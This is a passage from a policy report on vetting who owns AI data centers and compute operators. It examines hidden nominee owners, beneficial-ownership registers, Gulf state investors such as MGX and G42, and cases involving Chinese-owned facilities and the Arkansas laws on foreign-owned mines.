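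The best opportunity for a check was in November 2023, before the big purchases. Tan would have had to explain in his filing how he was paying and what he planned to do with the company. A plan to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips would have raised an obvious question about his lenders. If he had left the plan out, buying the chips would have exposed the omission within a year.

A foreign-ownership cap would have been less useful. On paper, the sole owner was Singaporean, so Megaspeed would have passed even a total ban on foreign shareholders in Singapore. The 50 percent rule would not have applied either unless someone first showed that a listed party was Swiftdata's real owner.

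Better questions might still not have been enough. The Fed asked First American's buyers where they got their money, and they lied. A prepared applicant could have told Singapore a similar story and had a friendly lender support it. It may also be true that Tan owns Megaspeed, in which case there would have been no hidden owner to find, though the test might still have exposed a problem with his finances or with Alice Huang's role.

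### What American registers show

The United States had begun building a national register that might have helped find hidden owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required the Treasury's financial-crimes office, FinCEN, to collect the names of companies' beneficial owners. The Act defines a beneficial owner as anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) reports that little of that register is left.

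In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies and U.S. persons from beneficial ownership reporting. GAO found that the exemption covers more than 99% of the entities that previously had to report. Only foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to file. The Treasury said it was reducing the burden on legitimate businesses.

Most states require companies to file reports, but these may name only officers, directors or managers, who need not be the owners. For example, filings for Megaspeed's American affiliate, which dates from 2024, name a 29-year-old man as its only officer and give a shop in rural Australia as his home address, according to EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang’s Home Address* (2026), citing Reuters.

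GAO recommended in May 2026 that the Treasury identify ways to address the risks that the exemption creates. The Treasury disagreed.

Even the full register would have been a poor tool for compute licensing, because the act had 23 exemptions from the start, including public utilities, pooled investment funds, companies that report to securities regulators, and large operating companies. Those categories would cover many operators and the funds that invest in them. Congress assumed that other regulators already knew these companies or that they were too visible to hide much, which may not hold for data-center operators.

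A compute regulator would therefore have to collect its own ownership records and set a lower threshold for disclosure. New York's 5% rule for private AI developers is a better starting point than 25%, though it also relies on what the company chooses to report.

### Registers that check their entries

Britain has moved in the opposite direction from the United States by tightening its checks on company ownership. Its public register of companies' controllers opened in 2016, but for years the registrar, Companies House, accepted almost anything companies filed. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Parliament gave Companies House stronger powers in 2023, and compulsory identity checks for directors and controllers began in November 2025.

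Identity checks should remove register entries that list toddlers or invented names as owners. They would not have stopped BCCI, because its nominee Kamal Adham was a well-known man with a real passport. To expose a nominee, the registrar has to check the arrangement between the nominee and the hidden owner, which no identity document records.

A separate British register, for overseas companies that own property, has required independent verification since 2022. *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), by Arun Advani and colleagues, found that information about the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public for 71% of the properties. Trusts accounted for much of the gap, and some of those owners were complying with the law. The study did not measure how often a verified entry named the wrong person, which would be more useful here but is hard to measure because a successful nominee looks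 like a genuine owner.

### Tools that could expose a nominee

Tracing the money is the most promising method, because a hidden owner usually has to supply it. The regulator should see the loan agreements and bank records behind any large stake, and ask the lender whether there are side agreements. It should do the same for the operator's own large debts, since Megaspeed's unexplained money appears as liabilities rather than shareholders' capital. A compute law could also copy the 1991 rule and require lenders to report loans secured by an operator's shares. If a foreign lender refuses to answer, the applicant should have to find another lender.

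Sworn statements are weaker as a filter, since people willing to hide an owner are often willing to lie under oath, but they are more useful afterwards. Singapore could establish that Alice Huang had misled the police about her role, but not that she had committed an offense over the server declarations. If a knowing lie about control were enough to revoke a license, a regulator could act without first proving that anyone had smuggled a chip. The nominee, the real owner and the operator's senior managers should all have to sign the statements.

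Intelligence agencies can supply facts that no applicant would volunteer, but only if the information reaches the right office. In 1981 the agencies told the Fed nothing adverse. By 1985 the CIA had identified the hidden owner, but it did not send that information to the Fed. A compute law should name the regulator as a recipient of intelligence and let it ask again after the first check. Foreign police also need a way to share information with the regulator, as Singapore's unanswered requests suggest. Secret reports can be wrong and are hard for an applicant to rebut, so a regulator should use them mainly to decide which records to demand.

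A single check at licensing would miss many hidden owners. Megaspeed changed owners twice in eight months, and BCCI concealed ownership through a decade of ordinary supervision. The operator should have to report new owners, large loans and changes in who actually gives the orders within days, rather than at the next renewal. Inspectors can also compare the number of installed chips with purchase and import records. A large discrepancy is a good reason to investigate ownership again, though it doesn't identify the owner.

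Fines would have to be much larger than those for AI developers. At the FRONTIER Act's $10,000 a day, a false ownership filing would cost $3.65 million a year, about a tenth of one percent of Megaspeed's assets in 2024. A hidden owner should instead lose its voting rights immediately and have to sell its stake, as the Fed required of BCCI. Nominees should face prison or a personal penalty on the scale of Adham's, because they earn only a fee and have much less reason than the real owner to take that risk.

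## Gulf state investors

Governments own most of the big Gulf funds, and members of the ruling families usually chair them. The Federal Reserve had to search for the owner behind BCCI's Gulf nominees, but a compute regulator would know who owned these funds and would have to decide how much that mattered.

It would also have to distinguish between two kinds of deal. In one, a Gulf fund buys into a facility in the United States, where American inspectors and courts have authority over the machines. In the other, a Gulf company runs American chips in its own country, and the US government's leverage comes mainly from its control of the chip supply.

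### Who stands behind the money

Much of the Gulf's AI money is linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. He chairs MGX, a two-year-old AI investment firm in Abu Dhabi (Dina, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, 2026). He also controls G42, an AI company that builds and runs data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, founded MGX.

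MGX invests money from outside investors as well as from Abu Dhabi. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion, and Dina lists global pension funds among the investors. MGX has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which compete with each other. In November 2026, its paper profit on Anthropic alone was about $20 billion.

| Investor | Who stands behind it | Known interests in US compute |
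|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi; Sheikh Tahnoon is chairman | Aligned Data Centers, Stargate, SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Anthropic |
| G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon, with Mubadala and Microsoft as minority shareholders | The chipmaker Cerebras, and its role in MGX |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi; Sheikh Mansour, another brother of the president, is chairman | Crusoe, which developed the Abilene campus |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar, under its emir, Sheikh Tamim | A $3 billion data-center venture with Blue Owl; Anthropic |
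| Public Investment Fund | Saudi Arabia; Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is chairman | Mostly through Humain |
| Humain | The Public Investment Fund, with the same chairman | $3 billion of xAI shares, bought before SpaceX took xAI over |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | Kuwait | A backer of the partnership that helped buy Aligned |

A small shareholding in Anthropic gives MGX no power over a data center. SpaceX, however, runs its own AI computers and leases capacity to others, so its shareholders are part-owners of an operator. Mubadala has also invested Gulf state money in Crusoe, one of the landlords at Abilene.

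### MGX in Stargate

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025 as a company that would invest $500 billion in American data centers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would run the company, that SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, would chair it, and that MGX was one of its first equity funders. The partners announced no operating role for MGX.

Reports differ on the size of MGX's stake in Stargate. According to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest $19bn in Stargate*, OpenAI and SoftBank would invest $19 billion each, and Oracle and MGX a combined $7 billion. If Oracle and MGX split that equally, MGX would provide about 8% of the four partners' money. Other reports said Oracle and MGX would invest $7 billion each, which would raise MGX's share to about 13%. Both percentages are based on planned investments, which may differ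 from what the partners actually invested.

It is also unclear what MGX would own a share of. By September 2025, OpenAI was using the name Stargate for its whole infrastructure program. SoftBank (2025) listed Abilene as the flagship site, though Crusoe and Blue Owl own it. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites that month without MGX. The three companies had argued over who would control the planned data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*. MGX was not part of that dispute, so it probably has little control, although it could hold an unpublished contractual veto.

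### The purchase of Aligned

MGX's stake in Aligned Data Centers is better documented. On July 21, 2026, a consortium including MGX bought the whole company at a valuation of about $40 billion, including debt. Aligned Data Centers (2026) reports 51 campuses in North and South America, with more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity built or planned, over five times Abilene's capacity.

The buyers were MGX, BlackRock's infrastructure arm and the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP). MGX is in the consortium both directly and as a founder of AIP, alongside BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia, and MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia, is AIP's vice chairman (The National, 2025). AIP's anchor investors include the Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's state investor Temasek (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025).

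The consortium has not announced how it divided the shares or whether MGX can appoint directors. MGX did get a board seat when it bought 15% of TikTok's American joint venture in January 2026. Aligned's managers are staying, and the buyers promise the company "operational independence," but outsiders can't check whether the shareholders' agreement guarantees it.

CFIUS's role is not public either. The buyers said in 2025 that they needed regulatory approvals, and they presumably got them, since the deal has closed. They had good reason to file with CFIUS because they were spending Gulf state money on $40 billion worth of American data centers, but no one has announced a clearance or any conditions.

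One CFIUS review of a Gulf investor became public because it delayed the stock-market listing of Cerebras, an American AI chipmaker. G42 had agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares. The companies changed the deal so that G42 would get nonvoting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it. The change did not reduce G42's influence as a customer. G42 had supplied 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, and it could have harmed Cerebras far more by canceling orders than by voting its shares.

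### What DataVolt and DAMAC promised

Some of the largest Gulf investment figures are pledges. According to a 2025 US-Saudi announcement, the Saudi company DataVolt would invest about $20 billion in American AI data centers and energy infrastructure. DAMAC, a Dubai property developer, pledged at least $20 billion in January 2025, when its founder, Hussain Sajwani, appeared beside President-elect Trump at Mar-a-Lago. Sajwani had earlier developed a Trump-branded golf course in Dubai.

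DataVolt belongs to a private Saudi group and DAMAC to Sajwani, not to sovereign wealth funds, so an integrity test would suit them better than it suits a state. But a regulator cannot vet the owner of a data center until someone names a site and an operator. If DataVolt or DAMAC built on empty land, CFIUS generally could not review the project.

### Microsoft's conditions for G42

G42 used to work closely with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both China and the United States. The following month Representative Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42.

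In April 2024, Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud and, according to The New York Times, to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The companies also signed a binding agreement on security and the responsible use of AI, which they had negotiated with the US and UAE governments. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments.

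Part-ownership was a security measure in Microsoft's deal with G42. Microsoft, an American company, bought shares and a board seat in G42, a foreign operator, which gave it the right to find out what G42 was doing. The weakness is that Microsoft was also selling to G42, so it had commercial reasons not to complain.

The break with China also shows why a regulator should require both the company and its beneficial owner to sign such promises. G42's investment fund divested from Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, reportedly took over some of the holdings. If so, G42 could truthfully say that it had left China even though Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls it, still oversaw investments there through Lunate.

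### The UAE agreement

In May 2025 the US and UAE presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. G42 would lead a consortium with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a Center for a New American Security report, adds that the plans allowed for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At three kilowatts per chip, as at Abilene, the full campus could hold about 1.7 million chips.

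In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, The Straits Times reports. The US government thus linked the two kinds of deal by making Gulf investment in American facilities a condition of supplying chips to the Gulf. This makes reviewing the investment awkward, because an official who rejected an Emirati stake in an American data center would also be stopping the UAE from doing something it had promised, and the UAE might reasonably ask whether it would still get its chips.

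The campus's first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is under construction at a cost of $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The war with Iran has since made the campus's location a risk, one that no ownership test would have detected. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites, perhaps with some underground. G42 says work is proceeding as planned.

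The United States has loosened its chip export controls for the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. In July 2026 it moved the UAE into the country group with the most favorable treatment, citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in the war (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

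Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, no longer need licenses for AI chips. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, thinks descriptions like this go too far. It reads the rule as keeping the licensing requirements but making exceptions available to recipients that BIS has approved by name. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) likewise describes an approval system for specific entities.

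Approving companies by name is a kind of owner vetting. It can work well if officials know the company and keep checking on it, but approval should lapse, or at least be reviewed, when someone new gains control.

### The Saudi agreement

The Saudi deal was less structured. It consisted of agreements between companies to invest more than $80 billion in AI, in both directions. Egan noted that the security measures for both countries' deals were still being worked out.

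Saudi Arabia's main operator is Humain, which the Public Investment Fund owns. Humain received the same 35,000-chip allowance as G42 in November 2025. In October 2026 it expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At Abilene's ratio of chips to megawatts, that is about 28,000 chips, with about 17,000 for the American customer.

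Humain's plans are far larger. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reports that Humain wants to build more than six gigawatts and is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and international investors. The company is wholly state-owned today but might therefore have new investors in a year or two. An American customer renting from it would want a contract that requires Humain to name them.

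Saudi Arabia has not received the UAE's special status. According to Morrison Foerster, a November 2026 rule restored license requirements for advanced chips going to several country groups. Saudi Arabia has long belonged to one of those groups, which the UAE left in July. Both countries are American partners with state-controlled operators, so the difference seems to be due more to diplomacy than to Humain's ownership.

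### Arguments for welcoming Gulf investors

Egan wants the United States to keep building secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia if safeguards stop those countries from overtaking it in computing power. The Gulf states have money, energy and permissive regulators, so they will probably build large data centers with someone. She would rather they use American chips under American conditions than push Chinese companies to supply an alternative.

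That argument concerns facilities in the Gulf. For facilities in the United States, the main attraction of Gulf investors is their capital. Aligned's new owners committed another $5 billion to expansion when they closed the deal, and few investors can invest that much.

Gulf funds also have a financial interest in security. If someone stole Anthropic's best model and gave it away, MGX's $20 billion gain could shrink quickly. An ordinary financial investor in that position would want the strictest security available. But Sheikh Tahnoon is also a national security adviser, and the UAE might value a frontier model, or a favor to another government, more than MGX's returns. He would have a say in both the fund's decisions and the government's.

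Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reluctantly argued for taking Gulf money in a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published. He disliked enriching authoritarian rulers, but thought that a company at the frontier would struggle without Gulf capital and that a purely financial stake was acceptable. He also warned that investors can gain soft power because companies hope they will invest again. An operator that has to buy new chips every few years would be at least as exposed to that pressure.

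### China and the Trump family's crypto company

Critics worry most about links to China. Abu Dhabi's funds invest there and in companies with Chinese roots. Dina reports that MGX has been exploring a multibillion-dollar deal for DayOne, a Singapore data-center company that began as the international arm of China's GDS. The purchase could put former colleagues of GDS staff under the same shareholder as the staff of Aligned, an American operator, though it would not give Aligned Chinese owners. A reviewer should ask what the two groups would share.

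A second objection concerns Gulf investors' financial ties to the families of American officials. Days before President Trump's second inauguration, a company that Sheikh Tahnoon backs secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The price was $500 million, according to the Center for American Progress' *How Trump's $500 Million UAE Crypto Deal Trades U.S. National Security* (2026). The family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, also has a stake in World Liberty. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.

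Under the July 2026 export rule, BIS will "favorably review" applications involving MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, called the arrangement "corrupt." CNBC's report, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), found no evidence in the rule that the crypto deal had influenced it, and the White House and World Liberty have denied any connection. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) object instead that nobody can tell what the United States got in return for the looser controls.

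The crypto purchase raises more doubt about the reviewers' independence than about MGX's fitness. Nobody has shown that it was illegal, and buying into a president's family business does not prove that an investor would let someone copy model weights. But the officials who would judge MGX's fitness, or negotiate its conditions, work for a president whose family profited from its chairman. Even if they cleared MGX for good reasons, many people would not believe them. The best remedies are a regulator whom the president can't easily dismiss and published reasons for each decision. A fixed limit would also help by leaving less room for favors.

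### Dubai Ports World

An earlier Emirati deal collapsed because Congress did not believe the officials who had cleared it. In 2006 Dubai Ports World, a company owned by Dubai's government, bought the British firm P&O for $6.8 billion. P&O operated terminals at six major American ports, including New York, Baltimore and Miami.

CFIUS cleared the deal that January after its initial 30-day review. Dubai Ports World gave the Department of Homeland Security written assurances about security, and the Coast Guard and customs officers would have kept their roles at the ports. CFIUS saw no need for the longer investigation that the law prescribed for some purchases by foreign governments.

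Most members of Congress learned of the deal from the news in February. Two of the September 11 hijackers were Emirati citizens, and politicians of both parties objected to letting an Arab government run American port terminals. President Bush threatened to veto any bill that blocked the sale. On March 8, a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block it anyway, and the next day Dubai Ports World said it would give up the American terminals. It sold them to an arm of the insurer AIG.

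Dubai Ports World met every legal requirement, no court or agency found anything wrong with the purchase, and CFIUS never withdrew its clearance. The company still lost the American business because officials familiar with the deal had not explained it to the people who could stop it.

Since Congress changed the law in 2007, CFIUS has had to fully investigate any deal that would give a foreign government control of an American business, unless senior officials at the Treasury and the lead agency personally decide that the deal poses no threat. CFIUS also has to report to Congress once it finishes a case. If Aligned's buyers filed, some members of Congress may therefore know what CFIUS decided, even though the public doesn't.

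The reform made clearances more careful and harder for officials to disown, but customers, local officials and most voters still found out late. Frontier data centers are already unpopular in some places because of their use of power and land. A compute regulator that cleared a Gulf fund in private would take the same risk that CFIUS took in 2006, and customers could not easily replace the machines if the owner suddenly had to sell.

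### Four answers to MGX's stake in Aligned

MGX's stake in Aligned is a good test of the four positions, because MGX is a state-backed investor from a friendly country and Aligned is mainly a landlord.

MGX would probably pass a fit-and-proper test. It has plenty of money, the managers who know the business are staying, and no conviction or regulatory order against MGX or Sheikh Tahnoon has come up in the debate. The regulator should still look at conflicts of interest, because MGX owns parts of three competing AI developers that might rent from Aligned or its rivals. This is close to the collusion problem that Heim and colleagues raised.

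Under a fixed limit on foreign ownership, whether the deal passes depends on how the stakes are counted. The real split is private, so suppose that MGX bought 15% of Aligned directly, that AIP bought 40%, and that MGX supplied a fifth of AIP's money. MGX's economic share would be 15% plus 8%, or 23%, which is within a 25% cap for a single foreign owner. If Kuwait supplied another tenth of AIP's money, the foreign total would reach 27% and exceed a 25% cap on all foreign owners together. If AIP is legally a partnership, the FCC's method could credit MGX with all of AIP's votes, because MGX's chief executive helps to run AIP, and MGX would then have 55% of the votes in Aligned. A ban that covered only foreign adversaries and sanctioned owners would allow the deal under any of these calculations.

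A case-by-case reviewer would start with the shareholders' agreement. If MGX had no seat on the operator's board and no access to tenants' plans, the reviewer could approve the stake and require MGX to report any new rights. If MGX had a director on the board, the reviewer could bar that director from seeing tenants' information and from contact with anyone at MGX who handles its investments in AI developers. The known-investor fast track would speed up MGX's next application, unless its ties to China disqualified it.

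If the government did not regulate ownership, MGX's stake in Aligned would not affect licensing. The license would bind the tenant that runs the machines, and the regulator would check who could enter the data halls or touch the power and cooling systems. These measures would prevent most of what MGX could do through Aligned as the landlord. Aligned's owners could still favor one tenant over another when renting out new space, unless the license rules also covered landlords.

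Case-by-case review looks best for a stake like this one, because the most important facts are in contracts that neither a cap on foreign votes nor a character test would examine closely. However, it relies on the reviewing officials being independent of Gulf money. A government that doubted this might sensibly prefer a cap, even though it would sometimes turn away a harmless fund.

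## Chinese investors

The Commerce Department lists China as a foreign adversary, and Chinese law obliges companies and citizens to help the country's intelligence services. American officials therefore don't have to guess whether a friendly government will stay friendly, as they do when they review a Gulf fund, but they still have to decide which investors the Chinese government could use. A state-owned phone company is an easy case, but a fund with one client in Shanghai or a company whose founder left China as a child is harder to judge.

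### MineOne and the missile base

In June 2022 MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought land in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and turned it into a cryptocurrency mine. The site was within a mile of F.E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses Minuteman III nuclear missiles. According to the US Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne Cloud Computing* (2024), MineOne did not file with CFIUS until after a public tip led the committee to investigate.

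CFIUS objected to the mine's location and to its specialized computers, some of them foreign-made, which it thought someone could use for surveillance. By law it may accept a mitigation agreement only if the terms are effective and officials can verify and monitor them. It decided no agreement with MineOne would meet that standard. On May 13, 2024, President Biden ordered the company to remove its equipment and sell the land. MineOne had 120 days to find a government-approved buyer, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024). Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base* notes that no president had blocked a real-estate deal before.

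The missile base next door was probably the main reason for the order against MineOne. The Treasury did not accuse MineOne's owners of spying or taking orders from Beijing, and the Chinese-made machines alone can't explain the order, because many American-owned mines use them too. If the same owners had built a much larger facility on empty land far from any base, CFIUS might have had no power to review it. The order also came 23 months after the purchase, whereas under a license requirement regulators would have considered the facility's ownership before MineOne switched anything on.

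### Global Switch and the Australian defense department

In December 2016 a group of Chinese investors paid £2.4 billion for 49% of Global Switch, a London company that owns data centers in Europe and Asia. By 2019 Chinese investors owned all of it, and the steelmaker Jiangsu Shagang was the most important of them.

Australia's Department of Defence kept data in Global Switch's Sydney building. In 2017 it said it would leave by 2020, at a reported cost of up to A$200 million. It moved its most sensitive data but then extended the contract so the rest could stay until 2025. In 2024 Global Switch agreed to sell its Australian business to HMC Capital, an Australian investment manager, for about A$2 billion.

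Nobody publicly accused Global Switch of accessing the department's data, and as a landlord it may have had little opportunity to do so, but the department didn't want to depend on that. The new owners kept the building, and taxpayers paid for the department's move, which took far longer than planned. Moving would be even harder for an AI company with 400,000 chips in a building.

### China Telecom Americas

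China Telecom Americas belongs to one of China's three big state-owned phone companies. It had held FCC authorizations since the early 2000s, and in 2007 it gave the Justice Department and other agencies a letter of security assurances. In October 2021 the FCC found that the company had broken two of the letter's five promises. One was to take all practicable measures to prevent unauthorized access to American customers' records, and the other was to notify the agencies of certain applications. The FCC withdrew the company's authorizations, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

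The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) recalls another finding from that case, that China Telecom Americas' network had misrouted large amounts of traffic, including US government traffic, often for several months at a time. Misrouting can be accidental, but it gives the company that receives the traffic a chance to copy it.

The FCC would probably have revoked the company's authorizations even if it had kept its promises. In 2022 the FCC also revoked the authorizations of China Unicom Americas, without relying on a broken security agreement, and in 2019 it had refused an application from China Mobile's American subsidiary. Each time the FCC based its decision on who owned the carrier, concluding that the Chinese government could influence it and that no mitigation agreement would solve the problem.

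### What the FCC proposed in 2026

The revocations didn't cover the carriers' data centers. The FCC had acted under section 214 of the Communications Act, which covers only common carriers, so a company that had lost the right to carry calls could still rent out server space. The orders also didn't apply to the domestic authority of the carriers' affiliates.

On April 30, 2026, the FCC voted to propose closing part of this gap. American carriers have had automatic permission to offer domestic service since 1999. The proposal would take it away from companies on the FCC's Covered List, which names suppliers that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile are on the list. The exclusion would also cover their affiliates, including any company in which they own more than 10%. An excluded company could still apply individually, and the FCC would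 consult the security agencies before deciding.

The FCC only asked for views on whether to ban connections to the three carriers' data centers, and on whether to exempt particular sites. It did not propose to forbid the carriers from owning or running the data centers. Some coverage went further than the FCC did. TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech* reported that the proposals could stop the carriers from running data centers in the United States, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List* (2026) lists the ban on connections among the key proposals.

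The comment period on the proposed ban closed on June 8, according to *FCC proposes a comprehensive ban on listed entities providing telecommunications services*, a notice from CAICT, a Chinese government research academy. No final rule is known as of early December. If the FCC adopts the ban, American carriers would have to disconnect from the listed entities' data centers, and a data center that sells connections to other networks could hardly survive that. A campus where one company trains its own models needs fewer outside links, so the ban would be a less dependable way to control a frontier facility than a license.

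### Arkansas and its cryptocurrency mines

States have moved faster than the federal government. *Foreign Ownership of Ag Land*, Pittman's July 2026 review of state laws, counts Texas, which acted in 2025, as the 28th state to restrict foreign ownership of land. Most of the laws concern farmland or real estate in general. Arkansas's Act 174 of 2024 is closer to computing because it amended the state's Data Centers Act and applies to cryptocurrency mines.

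The act bars any "prohibited foreign party" from holding an interest in a mine, defined as any stake above 0%. The countries it covers come from a federal list of arms-export restrictions. Arkansas's earlier land law, Act 636, uses the same list, and its sponsor named Haiti and Lebanon as well as China when he introduced it. The state's attorney general can order a prohibited owner to sell within 365 days.

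The constitutional challenge came from Jones Eagle, which houses and powers customers' mining computers in Arkansas County. Its manager, Jimmy Chen, is the sole owner of the company that controls it. He was born in China, came to the United States as a child in 2003 and is now an American citizen. According to the *Redacted Preliminary Injunction Order* (2024) of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, the governor's office announced in a December 2023 press release that it had referred his company to the attorney general under Act 636. When the attorney general asked for proof that the site was too small to count as farmland, Chen sent it the next day, but the investigation continued. On September 24, 2024, the company received a subpoena due the next day. Chen testified that potential buyers had lost interest or offered 50 to 60% less than the market price.

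On December 9, 2024, the court barred the state from enforcing either act against Jones Eagle. It found that federal law on foreign investment and arms exports probably overrides both acts, so it did not have to rest its decision on discrimination. A cryptocurrency miners' association won a second injunction in April 2025. According to the *Notice of Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025), that injunction rested on the same ground and also covered a related state regulation.

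Arkansas appealed the Jones Eagle ruling, and the Eighth Circuit appeals court heard arguments on January 14, 2026. According to KTLO's *Federal Appeals Court weighs Arkansas laws on foreign land ownership* (2026), the state argued that regulating land and public safety is among its oldest powers, and that CFIUS only checks certain deals and doesn't authorize them. Jones Eagle answered that if every state picked its own hostile countries, the United States would have conflicting foreign policies. The judges asked whether the company had sued too early. The court had not ruled by July, according to Pittman, and no ruling is known as of early December.

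Other courts have been more favorable to the states. The Eleventh Circuit ruled 2-1 that most of the people challenging Florida's law had no standing, because the law restricts people "domiciled" in China and they lived in Florida. It also suggested that their constitutional arguments would probably fail. A federal district court dismissed a challenge to the Texas law for a similar reason, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Case Law Index Corporate Farming and Land Ownership Laws* lists a September 2025 decision in which a Texas federal court rejected the argument that CFIUS's powers override state law. The Arkansas injunctions could therefore be overturned on appeal.

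A federal compute license would avoid this dispute, because Congress can't conflict with federal authority. The license would still face discrimination claims. The Supreme Court has long allowed Congress more freedom than the states to treat noncitizens differently, but that freedom would not cover a rule that singled out American citizens born in China.

### A fund, a founder and a spin-off

If a Chinese insurer supplies 8% of the money in an American fund that owns half of an operator, the insurer's economic share of the operator is 4%. If the fund's agreement keeps the insurer out of management and gives it no technical information, it can do almost nothing to the facility. CFIUS generally leaves such investors alone when an American manager runs the fund. Arkansas's 0% rule would bar the operator from running a cryptocurrency mine. Under the FCC's method for counting votes in partnerships,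 the insurer would have 4% of the operator's votes if the agreement kept it out of management and 50% if it didn't. A regulator would need to read the agreement to assess this investor.

Companies sometimes exclude such investors voluntarily. In 2021 the Chinese company Leo Group put $50 million, about 0.05% of SpaceX's value, into an American fund that was buying SpaceX shares. When Leo announced the investment, SpaceX objected and the fund returned the money, as later litigation in Delaware revealed. SpaceX was a defense contractor with secrets to protect and many other investors to choose from, whereas an operator short of cash might be less strict.

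China doesn't recognize dual nationality, and its citizens generally lose their Chinese nationality when they settle abroad and become citizens of another country. The duties that the National Intelligence Law places on citizens should then no longer apply to a founder like Chen. The FCC's foreign-adversary rule wouldn't cover Chen either, though it would cover a Chinese citizen who has lived in London for thirty years.

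Citizenship can overstate or understate a founder's exposure to pressure from Chinese officials. An American citizen may have parents in Shanghai, a factory in Shenzhen or a loan from a Chinese state bank, and officials could use any of these to apply pressure. A regulator can ask about foreign debts, businesses and government posts without asking where anyone was born, provided it asks every founder. Family is more delicate, because millions of people have relatives in China and nobody chooses their relatives. It would be fairer to consider family only when there is evidence of actual pressure.

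DayOne shows how hard it is to say when a company has stopped being Chinese. It built large sites in Malaysia and Indonesia while it was the international arm of GDS, a Shanghai company. In late 2024 outside investors, including SoftBank's Vision Fund and the American hedge-fund founder Ken Griffin, agreed to invest $1.2 billion. GDS's stake fell to about 36%, and GDS stopped treating the business as a subsidiary. The business, which has its headquarters in Singapore, took the name DayOne in January 2025. Later share sales have reduced GDS's stake further. GDS is also hard to classify, because its shares are listed in New York and Hong Kong, and for years its largest shareholder was a Singaporean company owned by the state investor Temasek.

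With GDS holding 36% of its shares, DayOne would have passed a test based on its own headquarters or on majority ownership, but it would have had trouble with the 10% presumption in the FCC's adversary rule. A compute regulator would also want to know whether GDS can appoint directors or veto decisions, whose software runs the buildings, and how many engineers still work with former colleagues in Shanghai. The regulator could at least see GDS's remaining shares. Megaspeed's separation from its Chinese parent looked more complete on paper but was much harder to check.

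### China's own limits on foreign owners

China has restricted foreign ownership of data centers since before the United States began to worry about Chinese ownership. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it agreed to let foreigners own up to half of some telecoms businesses. The agreement did not cover data centers, so Chinese regulators generally kept foreign companies out, with some exceptions for investors from Hong Kong and Macau.

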